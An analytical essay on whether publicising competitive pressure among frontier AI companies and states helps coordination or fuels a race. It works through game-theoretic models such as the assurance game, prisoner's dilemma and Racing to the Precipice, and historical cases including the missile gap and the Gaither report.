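# Does publicising competitive pressure in AI help coordination, or help those who want a race?

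## Competitive pressure, and what it means to publicise it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and the governments that host them, often cite their rivals to explain why they are moving fast. A company that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers, staff and investors to one that skips them. A government that holds back its own industry may see a foreign industry get ahead. Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or take fewer precautions because a rival may otherwise get ahead. It is strongest for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, and for the United States and China, where most of these companies are based.

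Publicising that pressure means telling people outside the race, or all the rivals at once, that it exists, how strong it is, or how close the rivals are to each other. Some people do this in the hope of coordination, in which rivals together adopt a restraint that none would adopt alone. Staff of AI companies did so in a public statement in 2026. Others do it for amplification, which means increasing the pressure, for example to win funding, exemption from rules or support for a build-up. People can say "We can't slow down unless they do" to call for an agreement or as an excuse, and whoever says it first has little control over who repeats it.

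### Four kinds of disclosure

A person who speaks publicly about the AI race may disclose how capable each rival is, what each intends, that they all feel pressure to compete, or how dangerous the technology is. These disclosures have different effects, and a single speech can mix them.

News about capability tells each side where it stands. A company with a long lead can spend part of it on testing, while one that hears of a rival three weeks behind has less room. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected close front-runners to make cooperation harder, because there is more to gain from betraying a cautious rival when the race is tight. (Formal race models take up this question in detail.)

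A rival can also be strong without being in a hurry, so its strength and its intentions are separate questions. China is the usual example. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear sign in China's public words or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. An American audience that hears only about the quality of Chinese models will probably assume that China is racing.

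Publicising the pressure itself can reveal motives, because a company's speed looks the same from outside whether the company is eager or afraid of falling behind. If several companies say openly that they would prefer to slow down but dare not, each learns something about the others' motives, and lawmakers learn that voluntary restraint is unlikely to last. An investor may conclude only that nobody is going to stop.

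News about AI's dangers concerns the technology, not the rivals developing it, and makes a reckless win look less valuable. But it also makes the technology more attractive, because something powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is powerful enough to be worth having first.

### A two-player example

Suppose two companies each choose once, at the same time, whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race. A company that slows while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing while the other slows is left open, and the outcome depends mostly on that number.

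| One company's payoff | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 (assurance game) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

Suppose the open number, the payoff from racing while the rival slows, is 3. A company that expects its rival to slow with probability p gets 4p on average from slowing, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Slowing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow if it expects the other to slow, and to race otherwise. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Two companies that are racing and getting 2 each could therefore get 4 each, without a new law or technology, if each came to expect the other to slow. A public assurance that raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 on both sides would move both companies from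 racing to slowing.

Now suppose the open number is 5. Racing yields 2 + 3p, so restraint, which yields 4p, would be at least as good only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. A company certain that its rival would slow down would still race, and would expect a higher payoff from doing so. Assurances therefore don't help, and joint restraint requires changing the payoffs.

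Rules can change the payoffs. A penalty of size f on any company that races lowers the required p to 2 − f, so a penalty of 1.5 turns the dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of one half, and any penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. Verification can also change the payoffs. If inspectors catch a racer half the time, early enough for the rival to speed up too and leave both with 2, then racing against a rival that slows is worth 3.5 on average, slowing against a racer is worth 1, and the threshold is again 2/3. A public promise acts like a small penalty, because a company that breaks it loses credibility. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) classes such statements as a relatively weak commitment device, and in this example a loss of credibility worth half a point would be too small to end the dilemma.

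Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival's restraint. Write a for the payoff from joint restraint, b for restraint alone, c for racing against a restrained rival and d for joint racing. Askell and her co-authors state that cooperation is rational when pa + (1 − p)b exceeds pc + (1 − p)d. They derive five things that help: more trust (higher p), a larger shared gain from cooperating (higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (higher b), a smaller gain from racing against a restrained rival (lower c), and a worse outcome when everyone races (lower d). If the payoff from joint racing in the assurance version were 1 instead of 2, the threshold for p would fall to one half. They use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else.

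Researchers disagree about which version describes AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat a race between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, at least while the benefit of coming first outweighs the perceived risk. Katzke and Futerman prefer the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence could bring war, loss of control over the system or a coup at home. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. The printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which does not fit the game their text describes. If the 2 goes to the side that races instead, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

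That is a very low bar, and another example in the same paper has a much higher one. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers falling under China's power no better than losing control. Given those beliefs, it builds, and it would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Calling the race an assurance game therefore implies that trust could work, but does not specify how much trust it would take.

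*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the type of game depends on how likely a disaster is. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the badness of a disaster, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, neither side gains or loses anything. Racing against a restrained rival is then worse than joint restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. As the post stresses, the badness of losing to the rival does not enter this formula. It does affect how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before restraint is the better choice. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is (1 − q)W/(qD). With the same ninefold ratio, it must be about 90 per cent when q is 11 per cent, but only 44 per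 cent when q is 20 per cent. If both sides came to believe the technology was even modestly more dangerous, that could therefore do more for coordination than friendly speeches.

Katja Grace, who writes on AI risk, has argued for years for a more radical possibility, that going fast may not be in the racer's own interest at all (*AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace 2026). The fact that people behave as if they were in a race does not prove that speed benefits them. If Grace is right, a company or state that understood its position would slow down without assurances from anyone, and only news about the danger would matter.

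### How information can help rivals hold back

Publicity, unlike private information, can create common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose both companies face the assurance game and would rather slow down. Company A obtains a confidential memo showing that B would rather slow down. But B will slow down only if it expects A to, and B does not know that A has seen the memo. If B has seen a similar memo about A, the doubt moves up a level, because neither knows that the other knows. An announcement that both hear, each aware that the other is listening, removes the doubt at every level.

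Askell and her co-authors, all three of whom listed OpenAI as their affiliation, built their first recommendation on this. They wanted companies and researchers to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. The errors they wanted to correct included the belief that safety risks can be ignored, a fixation on who is ahead at the expense of what everyone stands to gain or lose, and the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They also saw value in publishing what people already think, as the Asilomar AI Principles did in 2017. The many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, so anyone who reads the list learns that this wish is common and that other readers know it too. The argument is theoretical. The paper gives no case in which correcting a belief changed what an AI company did, and its authors call it the beginning of a research programme.

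Exaggerated fear is the error with the most obvious remedy, because there is evidence about what rivals are doing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote that they would expect a true race between states to involve heavy government investment in the most advanced systems, barriers to the movement of researchers, and secrecy about the best models, but they did not find these. They added that a state that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. Someone in an assurance game who had assumed that rivals were racing has a reason to change course if they believe these findings.

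In a prisoner's dilemma, the useful audience is voters and lawmakers, since the rivals have nothing to learn from each other. Voters and lawmakers can impose the penalty that changes the payoffs, but they are unlikely to do so unless somebody explains why the companies cannot restrain themselves. Companies sometimes explain this themselves. Askell and her co-authors recount that in 2018 Microsoft said people could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards. Such regulation would make all companies bear a cost that otherwise falls only on those that build safeguards voluntarily.

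The best historical precedent for the view that publicising competitive pressure helps coordination comes from nuclear arms control. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how a community of natural and social scientists formed in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Its members spread a new understanding of deterrence, in which a missile shield on one side gives the other a reason to build more missiles. They agreed on concrete aims, cultivated officials in Washington and kept in contact with Soviet scientists, and their work helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They explained to both sides how the race worked and proposed a specific restraint that would interrupt it. Much of this persuasion was private, so the case supports explaining a race more clearly than it supports publicising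 one.

### How the same news can do harm

If both companies hear that everybody is racing, and each knows the other has heard it, this common knowledge can coordinate them on racing as efficiently as it could on restraint. In the assurance game, suppose each company at first expects the other to show restraint with probability 0.8. Both slow down, and each gets 4. A widely read report then claims that one of them has secretly sped up, and each company's confidence in the other drops to 0.6. Both now race, each gets 2, and the report's claim has come true. Such a report can do harm only where reassurance could have helped. In the prisoner's dilemma it would have changed nothing, because both companies were already racing.

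In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and he classified many types. Several apply to an AI race. An attention hazard arises when pointing to a known fact raises the risk, as when a warning about a powerful technology alerts people who had overlooked it. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger. A norm hazard arises when information weakens a custom that people keep because they expect others to keep it. For example, accurate news that some researchers already ignore a safety custom may lead others to abandon it. Telling the truth therefore doesn't prevent these harms, but the typology doesn't show how large they are in a given case. It also leaves out false and inflated claims, which matter a great deal in what follows.

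For AI, the founding statement of the worry is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). It examines the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Race framing, the description of AI development as a contest that one side will win and the other lose, can be dangerous even if no race exists, because people act on the description. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that talk of a race reflected real shifts, such as industry groups competing for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of ambitions for global leadership. They proposed looking for other ways to frame the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

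Later writers have described how the damage might happen. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the narrative leads officials to read even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. He adds that it makes cooperation politically awkward, because whoever proposes it seems to be conceding an advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American narrative takes hold. Although Askell and her co-authors have faith in accurate beliefs, they also cautioned against needlessly adversarial rhetoric that might be self-fulfilling. Both camps therefore hold that beliefs about rivals drive behaviour, but they disagree about which beliefs public discussion will produce.

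### Four routes of amplification

Those who gain from a race can use news of competitive pressure in four main ways.

People who publicise competitive pressure can exaggerate a rival's strength or ambition. Outsiders usually cannot check their claims, and the people able to check them often profit from them. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying about China with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies inflated a foreign threat. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's later verdict that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They concede that some of these actors probably believe the story, which makes the exaggeration harder to police.

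Those who want a race can cite competitive pressure to ask for exemption from rules. They argue that regulation slows them but not their rivals, and so helps their rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the outcome in the United States as a "deregulation sacrifice" and finds the same sentiment in both parties. An honest report of a prisoner's dilemma ought to support a common rule, but here it is used to argue for having no rule. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the other side will never accept a common rule.

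Race talk also attracts money and new entrants. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit through investment as well as permissive rules. New entrants also make restraint harder to sustain, which the two-player example doesn't show. Suppose that one racer is enough to spoil the restraint of all the others. A company with a single rival needs to believe there is a 67 per cent chance that the rival will slow before it is worth slowing itself. With two rivals who decide independently, it needs 82 per cent for each, and with five it needs 92.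 A warning that brings in three new laboratories therefore makes every later agreement harder, even if it improves public understanding.

The last route is to use competitive pressure to justify moving first. The argument is that someone less responsible will build the technology if we do not, so we must build it now. Grace disputed this reasoning in a 2023 essay for TIME, which described the worry that a cautious laboratory that pauses might leave the future to a reckless one, perhaps in China. For states, a first move can also mean an attack. Katzke and Futerman think a country that believes it is losing might strike the leader's project or steal its results. Unlike the others, this route is open to people who do not want a race. Someone who sincerely believes in safety can make the same argument, and will sound much like someone asking for a joint slowdown.

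### What to ask of each case

The same words can serve coordination or a race, so we can learn little about a warning's effect from its wording and more from its history. That history includes whether someone publicised capability, intention, shared pressure or danger, whether the claim was true, and whether anyone could check it at the time. It also includes who spoke, who heard them, and who then used the message and for what purpose. A message that reached only one side's legislature could not create common knowledge between rivals, however widely the press at home reported it. It also matters whether the speaker named a restraint that the listeners could adopt. The scientists who opposed missile defence did, but many warnings about AI have not, leaving the audience afraid and with no obvious response except to race faster.

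The next thing to examine is what people did differently, including changes to budgets, laws, treaties and launch dates, and safety tests dropped or added. These actions help show whether people believe what they say. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, which a government wholly convinced by its own race rhetoric would be unlikely to do.

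The hardest question is what would have happened without the publicity. A build-up that follows a warning may already have been budgeted, and an agreement that follows a campaign may owe more to a change of leader or a shortage of money. If the rivals were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would have raced without the warning too, so it deserves little of the blame. If they were in an assurance game and close to the threshold between cooperating and racing, a small piece of news could have pushed them either way. Nobody can observe the alternative, but there is often indirect evidence, such as plans that predate the warning, decision-makers' private records, or the conduct of a rival who never heard it.

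## What game theory says when rivals learn how close they are

Researchers can use a mathematical model to compare the same race with and without a piece of news. They keep the rivals and the payoffs the same, change only what the rivals know, and work out how often the race ends in disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) did this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. That would be a reason to keep quiet about how close AI companies are, but the paper's formulas support a more mixed answer than its summary does, and later models have changed that answer further.

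### A race that the smallest lead decides

Each team in the model has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the other teams build none. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

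A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's safe win compared with its own. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit µ determines how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 0.1, no team can be more than 0.1 ahead, and a follower can always make up the difference by lowering its safety by a tenth of the scale. If µ is 5, corner-cutting usually can't change the winner.

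Armstrong and colleagues solve this race by finding a Nash equilibrium, or stable outcome, in each of three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

In the public setting with two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the follower must drop its own safety just below s − Δ to overtake. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays back, the leader wins and the follower expects (1 − e)s. So it stays back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that wants to win as safely as possible therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

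With enmity (e) at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution. A leader only 0.1 ahead can't simply decide to be more careful. If it tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while staying back would be worth only 0.3. Halving enmity to 0.25 helps as much as doubling the lead, and raises the safety level of a leader 0.1 ahead from 0.2 to 0.4.

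The table shows the overall risk of disaster for two teams in each setting, averaged over all the leads that chance might produce. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
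| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest setting in every case. A team that has no idea of its own strength expects to win half the time without cutting safety, and cutting it would make those wins more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that now measure each new model against their rivals' on the same tests know more than that, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

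There the answer depends on enmity. At e = 1, public knowledge is never the safer of the two. At e = 0.5, it is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. The abstract states only that more knowledge means more danger, but the body of the text notes this exception. The paper suggests encouraging teams to share what they know when skill counts for little and enmity is low, and keeping that knowledge secret otherwise, but warns that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

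When each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. That quickly becomes unlikely as skill becomes more important. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, and close races remain fairly common however strong the teams are.

Extra competitors increase the danger in the public setting. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent, because the gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams join. Publicity that draws in new laboratories would do harm in this setting even if the existing ones learned nothing from it.

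When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society*, they cautioned in the abstract that its lessons hold "should these results persist in more realistic models", but some of the results have not persisted in such models.

### When luck also matters

The follower's temptation is so strong in the 2013 model because the smallest advantage guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023) removes that certainty. In its model, two states race, and each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per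 cent of the time when m is 1, 62 per cent when m is 5 and 73 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

The development of the first atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring them to success, and physicists on several sides kept publishing important results about fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require. They spent heavily and tightened secrecy, and the Americans later went ahead with the Trinity test although Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

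Chance makes cutting corners on safety less attractive, because a state that does so may still not win, and if it does win, its technology is more dangerous. For two equally capable states, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, two states that know they are equally capable take every precaution as long as m is no more than about 2.2, whereas in the 2013 model they would take none.

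The next table applies the model to two states that both know the gap between them, with enmity again at 0.9. (The article itself reports averages over all gaps.)

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster, m = 5 | m = 10 | Smallest lead always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Disclosure can therefore ease competition or intensify it. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the follower sees little point in sprinting and the leader has less to fear. If they learn they are close, they cut safety sharply. That reaction is milder when the race is less decisive, and discovering a wide gap still helps. A weak state that knows only that it is weak will gamble, even in a race it has no realistic hope of winning.

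Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all gaps with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below 6 and public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state that starts level and gives up a tenth of the safety scale raises its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. So the information hazard identified in 2013 still occurs, but only in races where a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the chance of winning. In a plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that publishing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. They also cautioned against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

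It is hard to say which side of the line frontier AI is on, because no one has measured m. The article proposes only a rough guide, which is how certain the participants sound about what success requires. By that guide, AI has become more decisive, since companies now plan years of spending around the progress they expect. But the leading companies keep overtaking one another, which suggests that a short lead rarely decides the outcome. Someone who expects the next generation of models to take over AI research may still believe that the coming lead, unlike earlier ones, will be final.

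Publicity can change that last belief. In the model, both states know m and agree on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in future work, because a state that thinks its rival believes in a decisive race might cut corners even if it doesn't believe in one itself. They also warn that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress could raise the risk without any change in the technology. Their example, media excitement about large language models, looks much weaker given what those models can now do, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. A forecaster who persuades both sides that the winner will be decided within two years may make the race more dangerous without telling them anything about who is ahead.

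They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing state may run dangerous tests during the race. In this version, the winner's precautions account for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. Each state then benefits less from its own care and is tempted to rely on the other's. Weak states have a reason to be more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but this effect is smaller. When nobody knows any state's capability, with enmity at 0.9 and an even split, each state's safety falls to 55 per cent of what it would otherwise be, unless it was already at the maximum. Giving the loser more influence over safety raises the danger in all three settings. This version seems more realistic for AI, because a company in third place still trains and releases powerful models.

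The article's historical evidence is weaker than its mathematics. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail, which fits the danger of not knowing that a rival is far behind. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates public knowledge of a small gap, since an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons illustrate a small gap that stayed hidden and set off no race. But rushing a satellite into orbit didn't risk a disaster, and South Africa's rivals had many other reasons not to respond. These episodes make the mechanisms plausible but don't show how strong they are.

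### When the danger itself is the news

In both of these models, a disaster is never worse than the rival's victory at full enmity. Many people who worry about AI would reject that assumption because they think losing control of a superintelligence could mean human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts no upper limit on the cost of a catastrophe. Two states each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. A moratorium is perfectly safe, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing also increases a state's speed, and the role of luck depends on technological uncertainty, σ, the inverse of decisiveness.

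For two equally capable states, the results reduce to two thresholds for C. In both, s is the safety of racing, here 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ. If its rival has a moratorium, a state prefers one too when C is at least W(1 − exp(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1. If its rival is racing, a state still prefers a moratorium when C is at least sW(exp(B) − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1. When the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

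Below 1.6 both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Above 8.9 both hold back whatever the other does, which it calls Safe Harmony. Between these thresholds is Trust, which is the assurance game again. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so more doubt about how to build superintelligence makes restraint much easier. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

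A fourth situation, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the original values of W and σ, the leader would hold back unilaterally once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. A public moratorium by the leader can give the laggard its only chance to win. This result is less reassuring than the 2013 one, in which a wide gap made the race safe.

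In this model, two equal states would benefit most from learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they had assumed. If both raised their estimate of C from 1 to 2, they would move from a race that no assurance could stop to one that assurances could stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are already moving this way. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls in which most Americans saw a threat to humanity, that year's Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence about what states believe, because most of it concerns researchers and the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

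The results also depend on assumptions about risk and cost. The 15 per cent comes from surveys in which AI researchers gave probabilities for very bad outcomes in general, not for outcomes that racing would cause and a moratorium would prevent. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, C would have to reach 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a mutual moratorium became stable. Both states also share one value of C. The paper leaves differing beliefs about the cost for later work, though campaigners should worry about a warning that convinces one government and not the other.

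In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can use information about a rival to respond to that rival's next move. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, between a full stop and full speed. Fudenberg and Koh had in mind pacing the frontier, the 2026 proposal to slow improvement of the most capable models deliberately and jointly, without halting it. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. While the best AI model is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at rate β.

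Suppose α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent, g is one half, and the risk does not depend on how far capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is below 5 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint pacing from a level start is not. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. The 5 per cent threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. The 10 per cent threshold is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up if it slows while its rival races.

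These firms count only their own lost profits, not harm to anyone else, and they need no government to make them stop. Better safety research also makes agreement easier. If g rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 2 and 4 per cent. That may be too optimistic, because in the model safety improves at a known rate, whatever the firms spend on it.

Each firm now needs to know whether its rival has sped up, since the threat of racing in return keeps both at the slower pace. AI companies often have internal models that outsiders have not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between development and deployment, during which a firm can build a lead in secret. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above and a discount rate of 30 per cent, the longest tolerable delay is about five months when the risk is 5.5 per cent a year, and about two years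 and eight months when it is 7.5 per cent. Firms can sustain pacing despite any delay when the risk is high enough, but not even with full openness when it is too low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress.

This is consistent with the 2013 result. Learning that they are level can tempt two firms to cut corners, but if each can reliably see when the other changes speed, they can stay level without fearing that the other will pull ahead. A league table of models shows whether firms are level, but it reliably shows changes of speed only if it includes models the companies have not released.

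Even good monitoring can backfire when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can't resume once they stop. Each learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, and suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even between two firms that would both rather stop. Of these models, this one comes closest to the self-fulfilling talk that critics of race framing fear.

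At intermediate levels of trust, both firms might stop together on a known date. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can prevent this, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. In the paper's worked example, the firms give each other about an 8 per cent chance of being the kind that would stop, which is enough because disaster is so likely. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is possible. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, although this result depends on stopping being permanent, and AI companies could restart.

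*Racing to Ruin* also suggests that publicising danger can backfire. In the main model a higher risk always shortens the race, because stopping removes the risk. If the risk from existing systems instead continues after everyone stops, a firm stops only when the growth of the risk, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the present risk, exceeds the proportional gain in profits from continuing. Suppose continuing raises profits by 20 per cent a year, the discount rate is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is growing by 5 percentage points a year. If the present risk is 10 per cent, the ratio is 25 per cent and the firm stops. If the present risk is 20 per cent, the ratio is under 17 per cent and the firm continues, because it has less of a future to protect. Warning companies that the next step is dangerous could therefore restrain them, but convincing them that they are already doomed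 could make them more likely to continue.

### What the rivals already know

None of these models includes an announcement that rivals feel competitive pressure. The pressure is in the payoffs, which are common knowledge from the start, so a chief executive who told a rival "we are only racing because you are" would be telling it nothing new. The models can't show whether such statements help or harm, because they leave out the ignorance that the statements might correct. The closest they come is to include doubts about whether a rival would ever stop, but the level of trust is fixed before play begins and players can't change it by talking.

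The models also include no voters, legislators or investors, and the number of racers stays fixed once the race begins. They therefore leave out much of the case for publicising competitive pressure, which rests on lawmakers who could change the payoffs, and much of the case against it, which is that publicity could attract money and new competitors.

These models also assume that the information is true. The modeller decides whether capabilities are public, a signal that a firm has stopped is never false, and both states have the same figure for the damage a catastrophe would do. Emery-Xu and colleagues say they do not model a state's decision to disclose what it knows or to spy on its rival. So no one in these games can inflate a rival's strength to win a bigger budget, or play down a danger to avoid a rule. Economists have separate models for messages from interested parties, and the missile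 gap is a good case for applying them, because the air force that was estimating the enemy's missiles was also asking for missiles of its own.

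## The missile gap and the nuclear freeze campaign

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. In fact, the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959. It has since declassified most of the estimates behind the alarm, so we can compare what officers, contractors and senators said about Soviet missiles with what the Soviet Union had. In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement instead publicised the danger that both sides shared, and asked both to stop building more nuclear weapons.

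### Where the gap came from

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. A panel led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither was already studying civil defence for President Dwight Eisenhower. In November its members told him that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and spending about $44 billion over five years on weapons and fallout shelters.

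Eisenhower kept the Gaither report secret, but on 20 December Chalmers Roberts described it in *The Washington Post*. An official record in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents shows that White House officials disagreed about how to respond. Vice President Richard Nixon thought the published accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report itself and saw little harm in releasing its recommendations, though he wanted to keep its timetable secret. Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, opposed releasing even a summary. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, wrote that month in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles)* (1957) that, with few exceptions, he had already made the panel's significant claims about Soviet capabilities to a Senate subcommittee. Secrecy therefore protected little, and it kept the White House from answering the leaked version effectively.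 Eisenhower's press secretary could only insist that the report said the opposite of what some people claimed, as the *Press* (1957) of Christchurch recorded.

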